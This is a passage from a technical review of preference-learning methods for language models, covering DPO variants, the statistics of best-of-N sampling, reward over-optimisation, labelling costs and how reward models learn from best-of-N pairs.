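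Two features of the tasks also limit what these gains show. The untrained model solved only 32.8% of MATH-500 problems, and responses were limited to 2,000 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. All the methods may have improved largely by teaching the model to finish within that limit. In GSM8K and MATH, each answer was either right or wrong, so the graph never had more than two levels. On APPS, the gain over the untrained model grew with the number of levels, from 16.8 points with two levels to 36.2 with four or more. However, the last figure comes from just 13 problems, and Liu and colleagues count 329 of 400 problems (82%) as having two levels but also report that only 47% had two or more.

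A separate test suggests that much of GraphDPO's advantage came from giving DPO so little to work with. Yamashita and colleagues trained DPO on every pair in which one response beat the other under their rule, and gave GraphDPO and POLPO the same comparisons. MBPP consists of short Python problems, and the last three tests combine several instructions in one prompt, which in MathIF is also a maths problem. The figures are the percentages of responses that met every requirement, including a correct answer in MathIF:

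| Test | DPO on all pairs | GraphDPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 0.6 billion parameters | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, 4 billion parameters | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, with reasoning | 31.9 | 24.8 | 33.8 |

GraphDPO and DPO were close in the first five tests, and DPO was clearly ahead in the last. POLPO scored highest in every test, beating DPO by 1.7 to 5 points in programming and by less in instruction following, where some differences are within the variation between runs. The APPS figures come from a single run. Yamashita and colleagues also developed POLPO, so they had more reason to tune it than the other methods. Their results still show that a loss over the whole set of responses can beat DPO when both train on the same comparisons, though by less than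 a test against DPO trained on a single pair would suggest.

The evidence for MPO in general conversation is mixed. Gupta and colleagues trained on existing responses from UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. DPO reached 16.6% with Mistral 7B and 16.9% with Llama 3 8B. MPO reached 18.4% with both, and its weighted version reached 20.3% and 20.1%. On ArenaHard, however, both versions scored within half a point of DPO. The paper reports a larger gain with fresh samples from Llama 3 8B Instruct, 49.0% against 40.3% for DPO, but the DPO figure was copied from the SimPO paper, so the two models may not have learned from the same candidates or labels.

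LPO has no such comparison. Qu and colleagues tested it against three group-based policy-gradient methods, which also learn from several scored responses per prompt, and it was more accurate in 13 of 15 settings. An ablation supports using a joint distribution over candidates. When they kept the target $w$ but trained on each response separately, with the loss $-\sum_k w_k\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$, accuracy on MATH fell sharply. This agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that pairwise losses work better than pointwise ones.

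Methods that sample the same number of candidates can need different amounts of training compute. DPO on the best and worst of eight candidates processes two responses per prompt, while a loss over the full set processes all eight. MPO was therefore slower per step, but Gupta and colleagues found it ahead of DPO after equal training time with Mistral 7B. It also had a higher length-controlled win rate with 25% of the training data than DPO had with 50%. If MPO used four responses per prompt and DPO used two, both methods trained on the same number of responses in that comparison, but not the same number of labels.

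### Whether the lower ranks help

Labellers may rank the bottom answers less carefully than the top ones. Suppose they choose the best of answers A, B and C carefully, but order the other two at random. The answers' true scores are 2, 1 and −1. With unlimited rankings, a Plackett–Luce fit puts A above B by 1.05, close to the true margin of 1, but puts B above C by only 0.3, when the true margin is 2. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives margins of about 1.0 and 0.5, so it is somewhat more robust here, although less efficient. Using only the first picks would recover both margins, but would need more prompts for the same precision.

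Careless ranking of the lower responses therefore mainly obscures how bad the worst ones are, and does little harm to the choice between the best two. LiPO's weights would further limit the effect of these ranking errors. The experiments above do not test this directly, because programs or reward models supplied most of the labels, and a reward model's mistakes are not random.

How a loss treats the middle-ranked responses may matter more than random errors at the bottom of the list. Gupta and colleagues also tried a loss that sets a single chosen response against all the others. It scored 15.2% with Mistral 7B, below DPO's 16.6%, and 17.3% with Llama 3 8B, just above DPO's 16.9%. A likely reason it did not clearly beat DPO is that the second-best response is often good, and this loss penalises it along with the worst.

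Clearer evidence comes from a version of POLPO that ranks programs by their pass rate. It uses every comparison the stricter rule allows and adds others between programs that pass different tests. With the smaller model on MBPP, the extra comparisons reduced the share of fully correct programs from 44.7% to 42.0%. With the larger model, the difference was only half a percentage point.

Yamashita and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled task, where a small policy had to assemble a program that labels multiples of two numbers. With the stricter rule, the policy reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples, in all five runs for each of three pairs of numbers. With pass rates, it needed more samples for two of the pairs, and for the third, two of the five runs had not reached 90% after 512,000 samples. Extra comparisons can therefore slow learning when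 they reward progress on the wrong requirement. However, the stricter rule provides nothing to learn from when each candidate passes a test that the others fail.

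## What one more candidate adds and what it costs

A developer must decide how many candidates to generate before applying any loss over a set of them. The best of eight responses is usually better than the best of four, but each extra candidate raises the expected quality of the best response by less than the one before, and takes roughly the same compute to generate.

### The expected best of N

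Suppose the scores of possible responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the developer can measure them exactly. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the best. For a score of $z$ standard deviations above the mean to be the highest, the other $N-1$ scores must all fall below it. The expected best is therefore

$$m_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

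where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral for any rank, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. The values are:

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Added per extra candidate since the row above |
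|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.005 |

The second candidate raises the expected best by about as much as the next three together. Going from 16 candidates to 200 adds only about one standard deviation and takes 184 more responses. The expected best is never more than $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly. By symmetry, the worst candidate is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it, so the expected margin between them is twice the figure in the table, or 2.85 standard deviations for eight candidates.

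The unit in the table is the standard deviation of scores for one prompt. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the standard deviation is small and extra candidates add little at any $N$. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the same number of candidates adds twice as much.

Answers that are either right or wrong follow a different curve. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer among $N$ candidates is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p=0.2$ this is 59% for four candidates, 83% for eight and 97% for 16. At $p=0.01$ it is 8% for eight and 87% for 200. On hard problems, each extra candidate adds almost as much as the first while $N$ is well below $1/p$.

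### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-$N$ sampling generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. This procedure is itself a policy, so it has a KL divergence from the model that generated the candidates. To calculate it, describe each response by its rank $u$ among all possible responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original policy spreads its probability evenly over $u$, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over the selected responses, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

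$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This formula is only an upper bound, although many papers used it as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved this in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). The formula can overestimate the divergence because it ignores the chance of sampling the same response twice. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ is. At $N=8$ the divergence is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. The formula is usually accurate for long responses. If no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at $N=8$ is at most about 0.001. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy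 Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route and extends it to other divergences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that when scores are normal, no policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the expected score by more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Best-of-$N$ sampling comes close to this limit:

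| Candidates | KL divergence, at most | Expected best | Highest gain possible at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 2.75 | 2.93 |

The optimal policy from the DPO derivation reaches the limit. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, that policy raises the mean by $1/\beta$ at a divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$. With $\beta=0.70$, it matches the mean score of the best of eight responses at a divergence of 1.01, compared with 1.20 for choosing the best of eight.

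Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $N$ candidates beats a single fresh response from the original model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for four and 89% for eight. If no scores tie, the rate is exactly $N/(N+1)$ for any distribution of scores, because each of the $N+1$ responses is equally likely to score highest.

### Selecting with an imperfect scorer

All these figures describe the score used for selection. A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Suppose the score and the true quality have a joint normal distribution, and let $\rho$ now be the correlation between them across responses to the same prompt. A response whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean. The expected true gain is

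$$\rho\, m_N$$

standard deviations of quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove an equivalent result for reward models that are linear in a response's features. At $\rho=0.6$, the true gain is 0.85 for eight candidates, 1.06 for 16 and 1.65 for 200. The best of 200 by this scorer is worse than the best of 16 by a perfect one. Raising $\rho$ from 0.6 to about 0.74 at $N=8$ gives the same true gain as doubling the number of candidates.

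A developer can estimate $\rho$ from how often the scorer correctly ranks a random pair of responses to the same prompt. In the joint normal model, this probability is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so an accuracy of 72% corresponds to $\rho=0.64$. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with individual labellers at about this rate, but those labels were noisy, so the models' correlation with average human preference may have been higher. A correlation across different prompts would be misleading, because a scorer can learn which prompts tend to get good answers without being able to rank the answers to any one of them.

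The scorer rarely picks the best response from a large set. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds that an even chance of doing so requires a $\rho$ of 0.575 with four candidates, 0.751 with eight and 0.829 with 16. When the scorer misses the best response, the one it picks is often nearly as good. The expected quality of the chosen response keeps rising with $N$, even as the chance of picking the best one falls.

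Best-of-$N$ sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-$N$ sampling at any $N$, whereas in reinforcement learning such a model can do worse than a less accurate one.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

Reward over-optimisation is a fall in true quality while the reward model's scores continue to rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, selected responses with the smaller models, and checked the selected responses with the large one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from best-of-$N$ sampling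 followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and then falls. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, the peak is at a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. The expected best of 60,000 is only about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

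A few large scoring errors can cause such a fall, but normal noise cannot. As Gao and colleagues point out, if a score is the true quality plus independent normal noise, selecting for higher scores always raises expected quality. Suppose instead that the scorer is exact except that one response in 100, regardless of quality, gets a bonus of ten standard deviations. Small sets seldom contain such a response, and the true gain rises from 1.31 with eight candidates to a peak of about 1.54 with 25. With 200 candidates, the set contains at least one overrated response 87% of the time, and the gain falls to 0.83. This scorer ranks 99% of random pairs correctly and has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. At that correlation, the joint normal model predicts a gain of 1.95 for 200 candidates, so the developer could not have predicted the fall from either pair accuracy or correlation.

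*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which rare errors in the reward model do more harm as the number of candidates $N$ grows. A response with probability $3/N$ almost certainly appears among $N$ candidates, but it contributes so little to the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ that its own error can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/3}$. In the task the paper constructs, the shortfall from the best policy is at least $0.95\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/32}$, which at $\varepsilon=0.05$ is 0.02 for eight candidates and 0.12 for 200. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, but it measures win rate instead of expected reward. Win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, so it is more suitable for a developer who wants to win comparisons than for one who fears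 rare disasters.

It is uncertain how often real reward models make errors this large. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high scores without being any better than the original model, even with a KL penalty. But the reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors.

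Light tails do not rule out a decline, because the errors may be larger for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose a reward model's scores are normal within each group, with means $\mu_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_w$ for wrong ones, and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-$N$ sampling first improves and then gets worse. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

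$$N^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means one unit apart and $\sigma_c=1$, the formula puts the turning point in accuracy at about 23 candidates if $\sigma_w=1.4$ and about 270,000 if $\sigma_w=1.2$. A developer would need to know the spreads precisely to use it, and even then the result is only approximate. Pair accuracy determines whether the second candidate helps, but what happens at large $N$ depends on the upper tails.

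Yu and colleagues observed the decline on real problems. They sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with OASST, a reward model from 2023. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N=512$. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. GSM8K accuracy also declined with two newer small reward models. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was detailed but wrong and was not in the required format, so formatting errors may explain some of the fall.

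Their remedy is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and to subtract a penalty from a response's score when the prediction is poor. This raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at $N=512$. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1% at $N=512$, twice the result of combining it with the reward model, whose scores lowered accuracy there.

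More labels also raise the number of candidates that a reward model can usefully rank. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, and that they improved steadily with more comparisons. Training for four passes over the same labels did not raise the true score, but using four times as many labels raised it substantially.

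Aouad and colleagues put labels and selection into one formula. They assume normal scores and that a fraction $p$ of all possible responses suits any given prompt. The true gain, in standard deviations, is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pL)\}}.$$

If $p=0.01$ and $L=10{,}000$, the second term is 5.3, which the divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling reaches at about 540 candidates. Beyond that, the limit rises with more labels but not with more candidates. When labels are the constraint, the gain grows with the square root of $\log L$, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels adds only roughly 12% if $p$ is close to 1. Aouad and colleagues tested this form with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The value of $p$ for a real task is unknown,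 so the formula is more useful for showing how the gain scales than for setting $N$.

### Counting calls and comparisons

A model can process a prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate, but it has to generate each response token by token. With a 1,000-token prompt and eight 200-token responses, it processes the prompt once and generates 1,600 tokens. In online training, the longest response can also limit throughput, because an update may have to wait for it to finish.

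Finding the best candidate takes $N$ calls to a reward model, which scores each response separately. A judge that compares two responses at a time needs $N-1$ comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Finding the worst as well takes about $N/2-1$ more in a knockout tournament, since the worst must be among the first-round losers. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$:

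| Candidates | Scores | Comparisons to find the best | Comparisons to find the best and worst | Comparisons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 22 | 120 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 298 | 19,900 |

The tournament counts assume consistent judgements. If the best of eight responses has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, it wins a three-round knockout only 51% of the time. Taking the majority of three judgements per match raises this to 72% but triples the comparisons from 7 to 21, close to the 28 needed to compare every pair.

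If the software processes all the responses to a prompt together, as InstructGPT's did, the compute needed for training depends on how many responses the developer uses. That number is two for a single pair and eight for all 28 pairs from eight candidates.

Processing the responses together also avoids repeating the prompt. Cho's preference packing does this by masking the responses from one another, so the results stay the same. With the same batch size, it cut training time by 20% to 22%. Cho projects a cut of at least 37% with larger batches, based on multiplying the reductions in time and memory. In a separate test with a 72-billion-parameter model, packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast. Grouping examples of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast, and using both made it 3.22 times as fast, so adding packing to grouping increased speed by 23%.

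The saving from packing should grow with $N$ when prompts are long. Eight 200-token responses to a 1,000-token prompt take 9,600 tokens if processed separately and 2,600 if packed together with one copy of the prompt. With a 200-token prompt and 1,000-token responses, the totals are 9,600 and 8,200. Packing can then take more computation overall, because attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length unless the software skips the masked parts. Cho tested only pairs, so the savings for eight candidates are calculated rather than measured.

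### What a label costs

The price of a preference label varies with the task and the year. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a human label at \$1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above \$10 per prompt, and an AI label at less than 1 cent. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated 67 cents for a human comparison of summaries and 6 cents for one by GPT-4, excluding the cost of training annotators. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending \$720 on 2,000 human comparisons (36 cents each) and \$100 on about 50,000 by GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.2 cents each).

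Simple judgements cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people classified short TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for \$28, about 0.1 cents each. Comparing two long answers should cost at least this much, since each of these labels covers a single comment. Running a local model is cheaper still. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) calculates a cost of 0.013 cents per example from the rental price of its processors.

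### Two budgets

The total cost of a preference dataset and one training run is

$$C=M c_x+MN(c_g+c_s)+L c_\ell+T c_t.$$

Here $c_x$ is the cost of obtaining and processing a prompt, $c_g$ is the cost of generating a response, $c_s$ is the cost of scoring it, and $c_\ell$ is the cost of a preference label. Training processes $T$ responses, counting repeats, at a cost of $c_t$ each. With one pair per prompt and one pass over the data, $T = 2M$.

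Suppose a developer has \$10,000, already has prompts and a reward model, and pays for training separately. Generation costs 1 cent per 1,000 tokens, which *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* gives as the price of GPT-4o's output in 2024. In the first project, responses have 200 tokens, so each costs 0.2 cents to generate and about 0.01 cents to score. The reward model chooses one pair per prompt and a person labels it for \$1. In the second project, responses are long chains of reasoning of 10,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents to generate and, say, 0.5 cents to score. The scores supply the labels, so $L c_\ell$ is zero. The developer can then afford:

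| Candidates per prompt | Prompts with short responses and human labels | Prompts with long responses and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,960 | 47,600 |
| 4 | 9,920 | 23,800 |
| 8 | 9,830 | 11,900 |
| 16 | 9,670 | 5,950 |
| 200 | 7,040 | 480 |

When human labels make up most of the cost, extra candidates add little to it. Going from two candidates per prompt to eight reduces the number of prompts the budget covers by about 1%, and a ninth candidate for every prompt would cost about \$21, the price of 20 prompts. When generation makes up most of the cost, going from two to eight reduces the number of prompts by three-quarters. A ninth candidate for every prompt would then cost \$1,250, the price of nearly 1,500 prompts, and would raise the expected score of the best candidate by only 0.06 standard deviations.

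Extra candidates are cheap in the first project only because the reward model chooses the pair. If people had to find the best of eight, they would make seven comparisons per prompt and the budget would cover only about 1,430 prompts, or about 360 if they compared all 28 pairs. AI judges can compare every pair affordably in small sets but not in very large ones. At 0.2 cents per comparison, comparing all pairs from eight short responses costs 5.6 cents, while generating the responses costs 1.6 cents. For 200 responses, the comparisons would cost about \$40 per prompt and the generation 40 cents, so a developer with that many candidates would score them individually or compare only a few.

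## What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

A developer who has generated eight candidate responses to a prompt often turns them into a single training pair, made of the best response and one of the other seven. Generating more candidates gives a better chosen response but not necessarily a better pair, because the reward model learns from the contrast between the two responses. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which scores a reward model learns from such pairs and how the number of candidates, $N$, affects the number of pairs it needs. They assume that every response has a true score, that no two responses to a prompt tie, and that the labeller always picks the best response.

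### Practical pairs and their independent versions

Developers choose the rejected response in two main ways. They either draw it at random from the remaining $N-1$ candidates, which gives a best-versus-random pair, or take the lowest-scored candidate, which gives a best-versus-worst pair. With two candidates, both methods give the ordinary labelled pair.

The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs come from the same set, which complicates the mathematics. Pukdee and colleagues therefore start with versions in which the rejected response is drawn separately. In a best-versus-independent pair, it is a fresh sample from the base distribution, which is the generating model's probability distribution over responses. In a best-versus-independent-worst pair, it is the worst of a second set of $N$ responses.

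The independent versions can put the better response on the rejected side. If no single response is common, a fresh sample beats the best of $N$ with probability $1/(N+1)$, so a third of best-versus-independent pairs are reversed at $N=2$ and 6% at $N=16$. Practical pairs are never reversed if the selection is correct.

### The learned score

Let $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ be the probabilities that a response to a given prompt appears as the chosen and as the rejected response. If the two are independent, the data contain "$a$ chosen, $b$ rejected" with probability $p_+(a)p_-(b)$ and the reverse with probability $p_+(b)p_-(a)$. When $a$ and $b$ meet, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

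$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}=e^{r(a)-r(b)},\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and it follows from independence alone. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data learns this $r$ up to a constant for each prompt.

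For best-of-$N$ data, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a response from the base distribution scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ candidates is $y$ when all $N$ score no higher than $y$ but not all score lower, which has probability $F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$. The difference $F(y)-F^-(y)$ is the base probability of $y$ itself. Factorising the difference of powers cancels it, so best-versus-independent pairs teach the score

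$$r_N(y)=\log\frac{F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}=\log\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}F(y)^{N-1-j}\,F^-(y)^{j}.$$

Both $F$ and $F^-$ rise with the true score, and so does every term that contains them. The learned score therefore ranks responses in the same order as the true score, even though the true score is never observed. The same argument works for best-versus-independent-worst pairs, where the probability of being the worst of $N$ replaces the base probability in the denominator.

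When each response has a negligible probability, as long responses do, $F$ and $F^-$ both approximately equal $u$, the response's percentile. The learned score is then $(N-1)\log u$ plus a constant. This score depends only on how a response ranks among the base model's responses, so it doesn't capture how much better one response is than another. Its scale also grows with $N$, so a developer who moves from two candidates to 16 and keeps the same $\beta$ in reinforcement learning weakens the penalty for drift relative to the reward. At $\beta=1$, with the base model as the reference, the optimal policy is exactly the best-of-$N$ distribution.

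Practical pairs have no such formula because their labels are unanimous, which makes the best-fitting margins infinite, as with DPO. To keep the margins finite, Pukdee and colleagues limit all scores to between $-B$ and $B$. They prove that the average squared difference between the margins learned from practical and independent pairs is then at most a constant times $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs, and a constant times $\rho^N$, with $\rho$ below 1, for best-versus-worst pairs.

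These limits are of little use for language models at realistic values of $N$. Their constants contain a factor that grows roughly as $e^{2B}$, which is about 22,000 at $B=5$. In the proof, $\rho$ is one minus the base probability of the best or worst possible response, whichever is rarer. For a long answer that probability is close to zero, so $\rho^N$ stays close to 1 even with 200 candidates.

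### Margins grow while comparisons narrow

Suppose a model produces five responses to a prompt with equal probability. Best-versus-independent pairs then teach the following scores, measured from the worst response:

| Candidates | Worst | Fourth | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.71 | 4.17 | 5.16 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.54 | 8.75 | 10.98 | 12.69 |
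| 16 | 0 | 11.09 | 17.58 | 22.17 | 25.72 |

The margins grow almost linearly. In general, the margin between $a$ and $b$ is

$$N\log\frac{F(a)}{F(b)}$$

plus a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows. For the best two responses, $F$ is 1 and 0.8, so each extra candidate eventually adds $\log 1.25$, or 0.22, to their margin. Best-versus-independent-worst pairs add 0.92, because they also use how rarely each response comes last.

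A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the margin, so it can rank pairs with wider margins correctly despite larger errors. Pukdee and colleagues isolated this effect in their earlier paper by replacing a set of true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. The evenly spaced scores were easier to learn, mainly when there were few training pairs.

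The second influence on accuracy is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. Write $\Delta_f$ for the margin that a score function $f$ gives a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ that the reward model could represent, of

$$\lambda=\min_{f,g}\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of }(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\text{ over test pairs}}.$$

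If $\lambda$ is low, there are two reward models that look almost alike on the training pairs and disagree strongly on the test.

Pukdee and colleagues picture the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each response and a line for each pair that is thicker when the pair occurs more often. As $N$ grows, best-versus-random pairs turn the graph into a star centred on the best response, and best-versus-worst pairs turn it into a single line. For the five equally likely responses, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a test that uses all ten pairs equally, the numbers are:

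| Candidates | Best-versus-random: pairs that include the best | Connectivity | Best-versus-worst: pairs of the best and the worst | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.66 | 31% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 84% | 0.53 | 68% | 0.08 |
| 16 | 97% | 0.50 | 94% | 0.001 |

For best-versus-worst pairs, connectivity eventually shrinks by 40% with each extra candidate, because the third-best response almost disappears from the data. For best-versus-random pairs, it levels off at 0.5, because these pairs still link every response to every other through the best one.

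The theorem in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* allows connectivity to collapse as $N$ grows, but does not prove that it does. For best-versus-independent pairs, the lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with $N$. The upper bound does not, because it includes the base probability of all responses below some threshold, which does not depend on $N$.

The star also makes it hard to learn how the responses below the best rank against each other. In best-versus-independent pairs at $N=8$, the best response beats the fourth by about 1,275 to 1 and the worst by about 325,000 to 1. To learn from these comparisons that the fourth is better than the worst, a reward model would have to detect a difference in how often each beats the best, which both do very rarely.

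### The accuracy bound

Pukdee and colleagues combine margins and connectivity in a lower limit on accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the trained reward model puts in the right order. For best-versus-independent pairs, with high probability and for any threshold $k>0$,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\left(\left|\log\frac{F(a)}{F(b)}\right|\ge k+\frac{c_1}{N}\right)-\frac{c_2\,\mathcal C}{N^2k^2\lambda}.$$

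The probability is the share of test pairs whose target margin is at least $Nk$. The subtracted term bounds the share of these pairs that the model can still get wrong, because few pairs can have a margin error above $Nk$ if the average squared error is small. The quantity $\mathcal C$ measures how easily the reward model overfits, and for a fixed model it typically falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pairs. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $N$.

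Increasing $N$ helps by raising $N^2$ but hurts by lowering $\lambda$. In the five-response example, $N^2\lambda$ for best-versus-worst pairs is 4 at $N=2$, rises to 7.6 at $N=4$ and falls to 0.4 at $N=16$. For best-versus-random pairs it keeps rising, reaching 129, so connectivity alone gives no reason to prefer a small set for those pairs.

However, $\mathcal C$ contains the same factor of roughly $e^{2B}$ as before. The bound assumes that the reward model can represent the target scores, whose range grows with $N$, so $B$ has to grow as well. At $N=16$ the example needs a $B$ of about 13, which makes the factor about 150 billion. The factor accounts for nearly unanimous comparisons, but its size makes the bound useless for calculating the best $N$. Pukdee and colleagues instead draw the qualitative rule that it is better to use many candidates per pair when preference labels are scarce,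 and few when labels are plentiful and generation is the main constraint.

### Experiments with different numbers of candidates

Their synthetic experiment supports the rule. They created 16 random items, used each as both a prompt and a possible response, and used a small neural network to define the true scores. They then trained networks of the same design on best-versus-independent pairs and tested them on all pairs, weighted equally. With few training pairs, larger $N$ gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, $N=2$ matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$.

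The reason may be that training at $N=8$ includes few comparisons between two responses from the lower half of the ranking. For each prompt, these make up about 12% of training pairs at $N=2$ but only 0.2% at $N=8$. Out of 131,072 pairs, that is about 15,300 at $N=2$ and 240 at $N=8$, spread over 448 different combinations of prompt and responses. Such comparisons make up nearly a quarter of the test.

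Part of the early advantage of large sets probably came from cleaner labels. Because this experiment used independent pairs, the chosen response was worse than the rejected one in about 32% of pairs at $N=2$ and 9% at $N=8$. A developer who builds practical pairs with an accurate judge would not have that problem at $N=2$.

In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, supplied the true scores. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. Sampling more responses per prompt again helped most when there were few pairs, and 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce, and about as well otherwise. Three other base models showed the same broad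 pattern, with more variation at small sample sizes.

On UltraFeedback, small sets caught up with large ones given enough data but did not overtake them, even though measured connectivity fell as $N$ grew. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test does not cover all possible comparisons equally. The linear layer may also help large sets, since it applies the same weights to every response and can learn about mediocre answers from comparisons that do not include them. The evidence from real text therefore supports large sets when pairs are few. When pairs were many, generating the extra responses was wasteful but did not reduce accuracy.

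Connectivity does seem to matter when the training data come from a different source. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of linear layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback:

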